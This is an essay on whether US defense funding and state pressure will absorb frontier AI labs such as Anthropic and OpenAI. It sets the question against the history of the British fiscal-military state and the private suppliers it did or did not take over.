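# Will Defense Financing Absorb Frontier AI Development into the State?

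## What would it mean for the state to absorb an AI lab?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They grew with private funding, but armies and intelligence agencies now want what they make. Governments have long bought military equipment from private firms and have sometimes taken those firms over. People in Washington are debating whether defense money will pull the labs into the state in the same way. The debate is confused because people use "nationalize" to mean anything from a reporting rule to a seizure.

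An AI lab produces a very large file of numbers called model weights. During training, the lab adjusts these numbers over months, using many thousands of specialized chips, until the program that uses them answers questions or writes code well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model. A state that wanted control would therefore focus on the chips, the weights and the people who know how to produce the next set of weights.

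Chips are the easiest to find. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that a frontier training run costs $10 million to $100 million, counting only the share of the hardware that the run uses up, and that building the cluster of chips costs about ten times as much. If the trend held, a run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people, and nobody could hide a plant of that size. Many steps of the AI supply chain also have only one to three companies, while each good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

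Weights that were expensive to produce can be copied easily. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute. In 2024, no AI company reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Keeping out a determined foreign state requires the fourth or fifth level.

Skilled staff may be the hardest part of a lab for a state to take. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), jhallard raises tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down, as a limit on what coercion can achieve. A state that seized the building and the current model's weights might have nobody able to build the next model.

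### Who pays, who decides, who owns

The state is already tied to AI labs as a paying customer. Chatham House, the British think tank, estimates that the Pentagon signed $53 billion of contracts with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, and notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each signed deals with it by 2025. Such totals need careful reading, because a contract's ceiling, the most the government could pay under it, is often far above what the government does pay. Obligations, the money it has legally committed to pay, are a better guide to how much a lab depends on government business.

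Government funding does not settle who decides how an AI lab's models are used. Anthropic put its model Claude into classified government systems but ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A clash with the Pentagon followed, which *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review, June 2026) interprets as a dispute over who sets such limits.

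The state can also make decisions for a lab without funding or owning it. On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. It did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

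State ownership of AI labs without control over their decisions is so far only a proposal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has reportedly suggested giving US sovereign funds five percent of each leading AI company (Moon, 2026). A five percent shareholder gains when the company does well but ordinarily cannot set a release date.

Nationalization transfers a firm's ownership to the state. Absorption means that the state takes over decisions about what a lab builds, who may use it and when it is released. The Treasury could buy a block of a lab's stock without taking over these decisions, and the state could take them over while the lab stays wholly private.

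Soft nationalization is state control through contracts, regulation and legal orders while the firm stays in private hands. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay by the AI research group Convergence Analysis, sorts the government's options into thirteen sets of policy levers. Mild options include one-off contracts and requirements to report training milestones. Stronger ones include permanent government staff inside the lab, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and official approval before large training runs. Putting government appointees on the board would go further still, and the essay cites the 2008 treatment of the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent. The group expects Washington to combine levers as its security worries grow, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

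The weak point of this idea is the minimum that counts as absorption. If a single contract or reporting rule is enough, then banks and drug makers were absorbed long ago, and the prediction that AI labs will be too is almost certain to come true. Absorption requires more than that, so a lab that reports everything to Washington but still chooses its own release dates has not been absorbed.

### The steps from customer to owner

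The Cairo Review describes state control as a sequence. The state first gains visibility into the labs' work, then gains a say over what they release, then draws them into classified work. Ownership becomes a serious option only if these steps disappoint the government, or after a crisis.

The government already has considerable visibility into AI labs. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry toward defense needs, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before their public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order of 2 June then set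 up a voluntary framework. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a developer may let the government use a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing.

Such a channel may not stay voluntary. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, runs the classified tests that identify the covered models. A second law firm, Ropes & Gray, warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel bound to use the channel. That seems to have begun within weeks. The Cairo Review reported that several AI executives already believed officials expected early access and constant consultation around big launches. Outsiders could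 not easily check this because the government kept the detailed framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocates asked the president to publish the framework.

The state could gain a say over the release of models, which The Cairo Review calls conditional permission. This would cover access to training runs, limits on who may use a model, restrictions on releasing weights, and a government voice on models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities. The clearest instance is the Fable 5 directive, which came ten days after an order that disclaimed any licensing power. The government said it was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, while Anthropic held that the problem was limited. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm, so the company that hosts a model may also gain some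 influence over its release. Much about the episode remains classified or in dispute, and it is weak evidence of a settled policy, but it shows that a lab can lose control of a release decision without any new statute.

Integration goes deeper and includes secret development work, dependence on defense and intelligence contracts, government direction of computing capacity, priority access to chips and power, and secure sites for selected models. Some of this had begun before the June directive. Claude was already running in classified settings, and early that month reports appeared that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. The stages are better read as degrees of control than as a timetable, because a lab can do extensive classified work while nobody has settled who has the authority to stop its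 next release.

What would push the government on toward ownership? The Cairo Review names four possible triggers:

- a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold;
- a major training run or jump in ability that officials learn of too late;
- military dependence on the models, which would lead the state to demand assured access and the power to override the lab;
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

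The article grants that Mythos was an early version of the danger threshold. Pressure over release followed, but ownership did not change, which fits the article's view that state ownership comes late if at all. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that no court could resolve quickly, and the labs are tied up in cloud contracts, chip orders, energy deals and consumer products. The article expects something closer to the defense industry, with private ownership, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. It concludes that "soft nationalization is already underway." That is plainly right on the looser definition of absorption, but the evidence for absorption on the stricter test is one contested directive and a set of informal expectations.

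### The argument over a government project

The best-known forecast of a takeover predates all of these events. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He meant this as a prediction, though he also thought the project was the least bad option.

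His main argument is security, which he thinks might suffice alone. If Chinese intelligence makes stealing the weights its first priority, a private company probably cannot protect them. Guarding them would take harsh vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection of the data centers, and only a government can provide some of that. He also expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to be the most powerful weapon of its day, and he finds it absurd that a chief executive or a nonprofit board should command it. He argues that competing startups would race through the most dangerous period, when it should be possible to give up part of the lead to be more cautious. He wants a government to hold off authoritarian rivals and enforce limits on the technology's spread, but he admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent.

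He expected the turn to come late and suddenly, and he cites two precedents. In the spring of 2020, Congress went within weeks from near indifference to spending more than a tenth of national income on Covid. For the atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got $6,000, and the full effort began only in December 1941. The forecast was that the state would absorb the labs, but it left their ownership open. The project need not be literal nationalization, he says, and the labs might merge more or less voluntarily and deal with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does.

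An early reply, posted on an online forum the following month, accepted his premises but denied that a Manhattan Project must follow. It pointed out that the same reasoning would have predicted a secret state program for electricity, steel or computing, all of which armies need, yet in each case the government remained a customer. A stealth bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but the state guards only the last few steps of production and leaves the rest of the supply chain open. Nuclear weapons are the exception. The disagreement is therefore about what advanced AI resembles. If it is a finished weapon as soon as training ends, governments will fight to deny everyone else access. If it is an input that becomes a weapon only when combined with secret data, tools and plans, they can restrict access to those instead.

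This is a good objection, and the evidence since then is mixed. Although Mythos was a general-purpose model, Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release because of its skill at cyberattack, which makes it look more like a finished weapon than an input. Yet the NSA reportedly had the company's engineers on hand to put it to use, as one would expect of an input. The comparison with electricity is also imperfect, because an AI model can be stolen by copying a file.

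Belfield, in a paper dated September 2024 and published online in July 2025, disputes the forecast on grounds of cost and law, writing that nationalization "seems very unlikely". The government would have to pay market price, which he puts in the trillions of dollars, or expropriate the owners against fierce legal and political resistance. For decades it has had little interest in large nationalizations and little practice at them. The Defense Production Act mostly lets it put its own orders first. A seizure that removed future AI profits could hurt staff, who hold much of their wealth in company shares, and sink the stock market, since technology firms make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

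Belfield expects a public-private partnership to be more likely, because it would keep the companies willing and let them profit. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds under American leadership, with allied governments sharing the costs. He recommends this arrangement as well as forecasting it, so his forecast calls for some caution. He also supposes that Washington would make the main decisions and consult companies and allies. His view of who would decide is therefore much closer to Aschenbrenner's than "very unlikely" suggests.

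They disagree mainly about how alarmed the government will be. Aschenbrenner expects an emergency like Covid, in which money and legal concerns become secondary. Belfield thinks officials will treat AI more like climate change, a long-term challenge for which they encourage private investment and avoid vast borrowing. Neither can prove himself right in advance. The administration's conduct through 2026 looks closer to what Belfield expects. When the White House launched an accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. But the spring of 2020 also looked calm at first, and the period in which Aschenbrenner expects the emergency has not ended.

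Hardly anyone in this debate expects the state to remain only a customer. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that fears human extinction from AI, Barnett and Scher (2025) could find no credible story in which light regulation stays stable. They expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance. They consider an American national project unacceptably dangerous, chiefly because it would mean an arms race and hasty work on systems that nobody can control.

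Others argue about what should happen. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that central control would stifle new entrants and encourage cronyism, though it defines nationalization very broadly, including licensing and compliance rules. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want public ownership if private investors pull out.

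By early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed with a White House task force to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges were still voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The labs remained in private hands, and no merged national project had appeared. President Trump had said only that the government might take stakes in two of the labs (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

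## How did paying for war build the modern state?

Forecasts of a government AI project tend to assume that a state grows when it badly needs something for war. Historians and economists have argued for decades about when that is true. Much of the argument concerns the fiscal-military state, which organizes its taxes, borrowing and administration around paying for war. The standard work is John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989), which covers Britain from 1688 to 1783.

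In the last quarter of the seventeenth century, by Brewer's figures, France had an army of 120,000 men, the Dutch had 110,000, and Britain had 15,000, fewer than in 1475. France also had three to five times as many people as Britain and about twice the national income, according to the historian Lawrence Stone, who reviewed Brewer's book for The New York Review of Books in 1990. Yet from 1689 to 1815 Britain defeated France in one war after another. Brewer argues that Britain won because it got much better at raising money.

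### From a war to a tax office

War had become very expensive. Cannon, which spread after 1400, could bring down medieval walls in hours, as Gennaioli and Voth (2015) recount in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*. Italian engineers responded with thick earth ramparts covered in brick, which cost so much that Louis XIV allegedly asked whether the builders of one fortress had used gold. Firearms took training, so rulers began paying soldiers in peacetime too. Navies cost even more. In 1780 a 74-gun warship cost £50,000, ten times as much as the largest factory in England, according to a figure that Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues cite in *Dissecting the Sinews of Power* (2025).

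Governments could not collect such sums in the year they needed them, so they borrowed. English deficits grew in every major war from 1688 to 1815 and shrank when peace came, according to *Political Transformations and Public Finances* (2012). Stone cites an estimate that loans covered up to 75 percent of the cost of war between 1702 and 1783. The Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763 helped double the national debt, as Eloranta and Land report in *Hollow Victory*. In the American War of Independence, taxes covered only a fifth of the extra spending, according to the University of Oxford's *The British Fiscal-Military State During the American War of Independence*.

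Lenders needed to know where their interest would come from, so Parliament provided taxes to pay it. In 1689 it granted the new king and queen duties on imports and exports, expressly for the war against France. The taxes continued after each war because the debt remained. Between 1750 and 1820, debt service took about half of net government spending even in peacetime.

The excise, a tax on goods such as spirits, soap and candles, raised the most revenue. Officers assessed it where people made or distributed the goods. They needed to know accounting and how to use measuring instruments, and had to pass an exam to get the job, according to teaching notes in the University of Warwick's *Alcohol and the Fiscal Military State*. By 1725 the excise employed a third of all government officials, and by 1783 Britain had more tax collectors than Anglican clergymen. The military-history site Weapons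 and Warfare puts the number of revenue officers at 2,500 in 1690 and over 8,000 later in the eighteenth century. Brewer thought the excise came closer to the sociologist Max Weber's idea of a bureaucracy than any other government agency in Europe at the time. Stone was less impressed, and pointed to the huge country house built by the first two men in charge of its receipts.

A government with dependable taxes can borrow cheaply for its next war, and the cycle repeats. Investors kept lending to Britain even though it owed far more than people had thought possible. Henry Pelham, later prime minister, said in 1741 that the country's credit had held up "almost to a miracle". Each new war therefore began with more tax officers and more willing lenders than the last. By Gennaioli and Voth's figures, English taxes per head rose from about 1.5 days of a town worker's wages in 1500 to 15.5 days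 by about 1780.

Later research has revised Brewer's view that the growth in revenue came mainly from the home economy. Brewer treated the excise as a tax on domestic goods, but Dal Bó and colleagues split the archival receipts by product and found that excise officers had also taxed imports such as tea, tobacco and foreign spirits since the seventeenth century. Overseas trade supplied around 40 percent of indirect taxes early in the eighteenth century and more than half by about 1800. British naval and colonial power supported much of that trade. War therefore created the need for revenue, and victories also gave the government more trade to tax.

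In *Wars and State-Making Reconsidered*, Pincus and Robinson (2016) doubt that war made the British state, and they reject the label "fiscal-military state" for Britain. At the end of the seventeenth century, France spent more than three quarters of its revenue on war, Denmark 88 percent and Austria 93 percent. Pincus and Robinson argue that Britain spent a significantly smaller share than any other European state, and that historians have overlooked much of what it spent on trade and colonies.

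Pincus and Robinson's figures weaken Brewer's argument less than they suppose. Brewer was explaining how the government came to have so much money, and a state that spends 60 percent of a large revenue on war can easily outspend a state that spends 90 percent of a small revenue. Even in Britain, by Stone's account, the military took between half and three quarters of public revenue in the eighteenth century. But Pincus and Robinson are right that officials and taxes created for war can serve other purposes, and that some did.

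### What taxpayers got in return

The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote of Europe in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war." In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that war produced very different kinds of states because rulers used whatever resources were available. In Russia, where landlords dominated and money was scarce, rulers relied on coercion and built a centralized autocracy. In Venice, where merchants dominated, rulers relied on capital, and the result was a city-state. France and England had a more even balance of landlords and merchants, so they could field large armies and also pay for them. Over time, the rest of Europe moved toward their kind of national state.

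Ogilvie (2022), in *State Capacity and Economic Growth*, describes a Russian force of 35,000 soldiers with 13,000 serfs to move its supplies, repair its roads and dig its trenches. A ruler can force serfs to go to the front, but merchants are harder to coerce because they can hide their money or take it abroad, so a ruler who depends on them has to offer them something in return.

Taxpayers who funded a war wanted a vote on the next tax and accounts showing where the last one had gone. English kings had faced this demand since the Hundred Years War against France, when royal revenue doubled in real terms and Parliament claimed the sole right to approve taxes. After 1688 Parliament controlled both the money and the army. As one member of the period said, "'Tis money that makes a Parliament considerable, and nothing else."

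The Crown gained from this as well. People put up with taxes that Parliament had approved, especially as two thirds of the wartime burden fell on the rich. Lenders trusted a parliament to repay them, partly because the lenders and the taxpayers were often the same people. French kings had avoided the bargain by giving whole provinces and interest groups tax exemptions in exchange for loyalty. They then had to tax the peasants heavily, borrow at high rates and sell government jobs that also came with tax exemptions. By 1789 the monarchy was out of money and had to summon the Estates General, a national assembly it had long done without, and the Revolution followed.

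After 1760, the British government tried to make the American colonists pay for their defense without giving them seats in Parliament. This broke its own rule that taxation required representation, and it lost the colonies.

The English Parliament was useful to kings because its members could bind their constituents to whatever they agreed. Poland also had an assembly, but it required unanimity, and tax reform repeatedly failed there. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 but a twentieth in 1780, and its neighbors divided up the country. The bargain between ruler and parliament also depended on the ruler having little other income. In the later eighteenth century, crown lands and state monopolies provided 2 to 5 percent of British revenue but an average of 42 percent in central Europe. Ogilvie notes that rulers with this kind of income typically consult parliaments less.

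### When money decided battles

Medieval Europe and early China fought constantly without producing a state anything like eighteenth-century Britain's. Gennaioli and Voth argue that whether war built states in a given period depended on how strongly money affected military success.

They start with a model of two rulers. Each can invest in a central tax system, which means buying off or fighting the local lords who have been keeping the revenue. If there is a war, the winner takes the revenue of both countries, less whatever the fighting destroys. A ruler gains by attacking when

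p × σ × (R₁ + R₂) ≥ R₁

Here R₁ is the ruler's revenue, R₂ is the rival's, p is the ruler's chance of winning, and σ is the share of revenue that survives the war.

War gives rulers more reason to build a tax system when money helps them win. Suppose a rich ruler collects 60, a poor one collects 40, and war destroys a tenth of the total. If money doesn't affect the fighting, each has an even chance of winning the remaining 90, so war is worth 45 to each. The poor ruler gains 5 on average by attacking, and the rich one loses 15. Extra revenue mostly makes a ruler a better target, so neither has much reason to build a tax system. If money instead gives the rich ruler an 80 percent chance of winning, war is worth 72 to him and 18 to his rival, so he is the one who attacks. Rulers of cohesive countries then rush to raise revenue, but a ruler who would have to fight every province for it may sensibly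 give up, because he would probably lose the war anyway.

To test the model, the two economists collected 374 European battles from 1500 to 1800 and looked up each side's tax revenue and population at the nearest available date. Before 1650, the side with more revenue won less than half the time, and a larger advantage did not improve its chances. After 1650, its chances rose with its advantage, and it was up to three times as likely to win as its poorer opponent. Differences in population had no systematic effect.

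Their regressions are less striking than this simple comparison. Over the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the revenue advantage raised the chance of winning from 54.5 to 62.8 percent. The estimated effect of money is larger after 1650 than before, which fits the theory. But the earlier estimate uses only 38 battles, and the difference is well within the margin of error, so the break at 1650 is less certain than it looks in the graphs.

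The prediction that some states give up is more unusual. To examine it, Gennaioli and Voth tracked taxes per head, measured in days' wages, across 17 European states in fifty-year periods. They counted a state as divided if it was large, had a mixed population and covered land that many separate states had ruled in 1300. Before 1650, taxes by this measure never fell from one period to the next in cohesive states, but fell in an eighth of cases in divided ones. After 1650, they fell in an eighth of cases in cohesive states and a third in divided ones. Gennaioli and Voth say these correlations do not prove that changes in warfare caused the divergence.

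Ogilvie objects, more basically, that the money a central government collects is a poor measure of what a state can do, because it leaves out local taxes, payments in grain and forced labor. Russia looks weak by this measure, yet it fielded very large armies. Some states that seem to have dropped out may have been paying for war in ways that tax records do not show. She also finds that English revenue per head stayed close to that of France and Prussia until nearly 1800. If so, taxes alone cannot explain Britain's victories, and its ability to borrow probably mattered more.

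### Wars on other people's money

War does not seem to build states by itself. The new republics of nineteenth-century Latin America fought many wars but came out with debts instead of strong tax offices. The sociologist Miguel Angel Centeno argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that this happened partly because their governments could borrow abroad and so did not have to tax their own elites.

Didac Queralt extended the argument to the rest of the world in *Pawned States* (2022) and summarized it in Broadstreet's *Foreign Loans and State Weakening*. After the Napoleonic Wars, investors in London began lending to dozens of governments with little record of repayment. Using data from more than 90 countries, Queralt shows that these new borrowers paid interest rates similar to those European rulers had paid before 1800. Many defaulted, but investors still lent to them.

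Governments could borrow for war because they pledged collateral, such as a customs house, a railway or a state monopoly. If a government stopped paying, the bondholders took over the asset and ran it until they had their money back. Queralt examined more than 700 loans floated in London between 1858 and 1914 and found that such pledges lowered the interest that poorer countries paid. The loans tempted rulers, who could fight a war without hiring tax officials or sharing power with taxpayers. But after a default, the state had fewer sources of revenue and soon needed another loan.

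The effect of war debt on the state depended heavily on who the lenders were. A king who cheated lenders at home could expect them to refuse the next loan or even back a rival for the throne, so he had good reason to build a tax system that could repay them. Foreign bondholders who could seize the customs house did not need the country to have good tax officials. Queralt argues that early European rulers built tax systems because they had to answer to lenders at home, not because they were more public-spirited than later rulers elsewhere. Japan, which borrowed abroad but also had strong credit markets at home, did build up its tax system.

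Queralt's earlier article, *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run*, directly compared the two ways of paying for war. Wars paid for with taxes left behind a greater capacity to tax, along with power-sharing institutions that helped it last. Wars paid for with foreign loans did not, if the borrower defaulted and settled without using tax money. But Queralt also shows that unstable governments with weak tax systems were the most likely to borrow abroad, so some of them might have stayed weak whatever they did. Still, the mechanism is convincing, and Tilly had noticed a similar pattern in the twentieth century, when armies that got their money and weapons from Washington or Moscow had little need to bargain with civilians at home.

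War therefore builds the state when taxpayers pay for it. Taxpayers have mostly not paid for frontier AI. Private investors paid for the chips and the researchers, and the Pentagon can buy the use of a finished model without asking Congress to fund its development. Congress has therefore had much less occasion to demand accounts or attach conditions than if it had appropriated the money.

The comparison with Queralt's borrowers is limited, because the United States already has a strong tax system that private spending on AI will not undo. But it may lack an equivalent of the excise officer, an official who knows the business well enough to check what the producer reports. Unlike bondholders, investors in AI labs have a claim on a company rather than on the Treasury, so they have no particular reason to want a more capable or more accountable government. If private money ran out and the labs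 turned to Congress, the old bargain could return, because legislators would then have something to withhold. Congress can also pass laws about companies it does not fund, though public money is its source of leverage with the longest record.

None of this scholarship predicts what happens to the firms that supply a war. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, rulers turn revenue directly into armies, and there are no shipbuilders or gunmakers. The taxes collected by Brewer's officers could fund a royal dockyard or a private shipbuilder equally well, and some historians prefer to speak of a "contractor state", which wages war by buying from private suppliers. Governments did not always take over even tax collection. After Prussia conquered Silesia in 1740, it replaced the tax farmers (private businessmen who collected taxes for a profit) with salaried officials and more than doubled its revenue there.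 France kept its tax farmers until the Revolution, and its taxes rose too.

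## Which private suppliers did early modern states take over?

The eighteenth-century Royal Navy bought most of what it used from private businesses, including food, hemp for ropes and many of its ships. In *Sustaining the Fleet* (2010), Roger Knight and Martin Wilcox studied how it fed its crews. Their term "contractor state" appealed to historians who felt that work on the fiscal-military state had explained how governments raised money for war but not how they spent it. In *The Contractor State and Its Implications, 1659-1815*, Harding and Solbes Ferri (2012) distinguish between governments controlling resources directly and relying on merchants' wish to profit by supplying them.

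Most suppliers stayed private, however much the state spent with them. Britain took over a few, but rarely because of the size of the military budget.

### Why war enlarged private business

Parrott's *The Business of War* argues that wholly state-run armies and navies are the exception, and that European governments pursued them only from about 1760 to 1960. Historians used to describe private war-making as dying out as states grew stronger. Before about 1760, rulers hired contractors to raise regiments, build fortresses and even run entire naval operations. The practice peaked in the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, when commanders such as Albrecht von Wallenstein raised whole armies for the Holy Roman Emperor.

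Rulers first turned to contractors because they expected wars to be short, and foundries and dockyards were expensive. As wars grew longer, rulers could not keep fighting without them. In the Cambridge University Press interview *David Parrott on 'The Business of War'* (2012), Parrott adds that rulers gave up considerable control over their armies in return. The Emperor, for example, came to doubt the loyalty of his contractor Wallenstein, whom imperial officers killed in 1634.

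Younger (2013), reviewing Parrott's book, agrees that historians have underrated private enterprise. But he points out that a contractor who lived on a ruler's money and acted with the ruler's permission was arguably already part of the state. He also complains that the book leaves out Britain almost entirely.

Eighteenth-century governments pushed soldiers out of the supply business, but other businessmen took their place. *War and economy. Rediscovering the eighteenth-century military entrepreneur* (Torres-Sánchez, Brandon and 't Hart, 2017) reports that British colonels lost most of the provisioning of their regiments to civilian agents. One of these, John Calcraft, was agent for 52 regiments by 1761. *Mobilising Resources for the Army and Navy in the Eighteenth-Century Spanish Empire* (Brandon, Solbes Ferri and Valdez-Bubnov, 2021) describes a similar change in Spain, where the crown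 took the buying of uniforms away from officers and gave it to a few privileged merchants.

Contractors survived mainly because military demand was erratic. Frederick the Great of Prussia canceled his musket orders at the end of a war, and in 1747 his main arms makers had to dismiss over a third of their 200 skilled craftsmen. Six years later he suddenly wanted muskets again. Birmingham's gunmakers coped much better. When the British government ordered 25,000 muskets from them in 1756, they delivered surprisingly quickly because private buyers had kept them busy between wars. Many of those buyers were slave traders. Radburn, in *The British Gunpowder Industry and the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, notes that merchants exchanged British guns for enslaved people in Africa, and that this market mattered most in peacetime, when the state bought few weapons.

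Buying well also took a capable bureaucracy. The Victualling Board, which fed the navy, was fairly disorganized early in the eighteenth century. By the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France, it was managing thousands of contracts, checking deliveries and getting reasonable prices, according to Knight and Wilcox, cited in *Économie politique et État militaro-fiscal*, a French review of the field. Most of its suppliers were middling merchants, millers and bakers, and it could play them off against each other.

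Spain relied on a few large firms. Torres Sanchez (2016), in *Military Entrepreneurs and the Spanish Contractor State in the Eighteenth Century*, argues that the crown granted monopolies to gain more control over its suppliers and ensure they were solvent, but that the crown and its suppliers came to depend on each other in a way that was risky. When the state's finances faltered and a monopolist neared bankruptcy, often the only remedy was to grant it another monopoly.

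### Tax collectors, shipyards and powder mills

The English Crown took over tax collection from private businessmen in the late seventeenth century. It had leased the customs to syndicates of tax farmers, who paid a fixed rent, kept whatever they collected above it and lent the Crown money in advance. In 1671 a syndicate that had agreed terms for the next lease asked for more concessions at the last moment, and the Crown appointed salaried commissioners instead. It did the same with the excise in 1683 and the hearth tax in 1684. The main motive was money, since trade was growing and the farmers kept the surplus. Revenue rose, although the trade boom would have raised it anyway. The takeover was also cheap, because the Crown only had to let a lease lapse rather than buy a company, and in the excise it inherited a national organization that the farmers had built.

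The British state owned shipyards but never took over the shipbuilding industry. The royal dockyards coped in peacetime but fell behind whenever a war began. During the wars of 1739 to 1748 the navy bought heavily from merchant yards, and a royal yard had to take over only one contract. Lord Sandwich, who ran the navy, firmly opposed private shipbuilding, yet in 1781 he admitted that contractors would have to build the new ships. According to Harding and Solbes Ferri, private yards were building almost all British warships by the end of the century. The royal yards remained useful for repairs and as a reserve.

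Britain did take over some of its gunpowder suppliers, at least for a while. The Board of Ordnance, which supplied the army and navy with weapons, bought the mills at Faversham in Kent in 1759, during the Seven Years' War. It paid £5,682, according to *The Royal Arsenal* (Hogg, 1963). In 1787 it paid £10,000 for a second set of mills, at Waltham Abbey, north of London, which needed another £8,000 of repairs.

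Perrott's *Becoming Royal* makes a good case that the state had no plan to nationalize the gunpowder industry. In 1783 ministers were close to selling Faversham, because private manufacturers had told them that the state could not make powder for less than £10 a barrel. William Congreve, an artillery officer, talked them out of it and urged them to buy more mills. In 1779 he had inspected the navy's powder at Plymouth and found only four barrels in a hundred fit for use. Damp storage also ruins powder, so the manufacturers may not have been to blame for all the bad barrels.

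Congreve later reported that he had raised Faversham's output from 3,500 barrels to 9,000, and that Waltham Abbey had paid off a debt of £23,000 in nine years. These figures deserve some suspicion because they come from a petition in which he asked the prime minister for a larger pension. He also claimed that the royal mills let the government "keep the Contractors in Order and make them supply better Powder". That is plausible whatever the savings were, because once the Board made powder itself, it knew what powder cost and how good it could be.

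The Board kept buying powder from private merchants. Under naval regulations in Curtis's and Harvey's *Papers & Sketches relating to the Manufacture of Gunpowder*, warships got a third of their powder from the royal mills and two thirds from merchants, while ships going to foreign stations got two thirds from the royal mills and a third from merchants. The royal mills at Waltham Abbey made 25,000 barrels in 1814, near the end of the Napoleonic Wars, but could make only 3,500 by 1829. The Board auctioned its Faversham mills in 1825, mostly to a private powder maker, and sold its third set of mills, at Ballincollig in Ireland, in 1834.

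Spain's seizure of private cannon foundries shows how a takeover can go wrong. In the mid-eighteenth century, both France and Spain wanted to adopt a new method of casting guns. The French navy worked with two private ironmasters, who solved the technical problems and helped spread the method. The Spanish state refused to work with private founders, seized some of their foundries and put the military in charge. When it tested its guns in bulk in 1772, huge numbers failed. By then it had lost the people who knew how to run the foundries. Torres-Sánchez and colleagues explain that it could not go back to its old suppliers and had to buy cannon abroad, some of them from a French ironmaster.

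### The Bank of England

The Bank of England was much more important to British war finance than any powder mill, yet it stayed private for 252 years. In 1694 its founders lent the government £1.2 million at 8 percent for the war against France and received a bank charter in return. Later governments renewed the charter in exchange for further loans. They had little reason to buy the Bank while its shareholders were willing to lend, and lenders trusted it partly because it was not part of the government.

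The state gained control of the Bank long before it took ownership. In 1797, when the Bank was short of gold, the Privy Council ordered it to stop exchanging its notes for coin, and the ban lasted until 1821. An act of 1844 limited the notes it could issue. In 1917 the governor tried to block the Treasury's use of gold held in Canada, and the chancellor of the exchequer forced him to back down. By 1936 a later governor, Montagu Norman, was assuring ministers that the Bank would follow their directions as willingly as if the law compelled it.

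Parliament bought the Bank of England in 1946. Shareholders received government stock that paid the same income as before, and the Treasury gained the legal power to direct the Bank. The Bank had already followed the Treasury's wishes for years, so the purchase changed its legal position more than its conduct.

### The East India Company

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters let it make war, and in 1765, after its army had won control of Bengal, it took over tax collection there. The company now governed millions of people, and the British government had no settled way of directing it, although from 1767 the government demanded £400,000 a year from the company.

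Bengal brought in less money than hoped. A severe famine struck in 1769 and 1770, military costs rose, and unsold tea piled up in London, yet the Company increased its dividend. When a banking panic hit in 1772, it could not meet its debts and asked the government for help. The next year Parliament lent it £1.4 million and limited its dividend until it had repaid the loan.

Parliament also passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which named a governor-general and four councillors for Bengal and created a royal court in Calcutta. The directors now had to show ministers their correspondence about revenue, war and government. The state gained mostly information from the rescue, plus a say in the top appointments.

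This did not work well because the councillors quarreled with the governor-general, Warren Hastings, and letters from London took months to arrive. In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed putting the Company's whole business under commissioners named by Parliament. His opponents said he wanted the Company's well-paid jobs for his friends, and George III persuaded the House of Lords to reject the bill.

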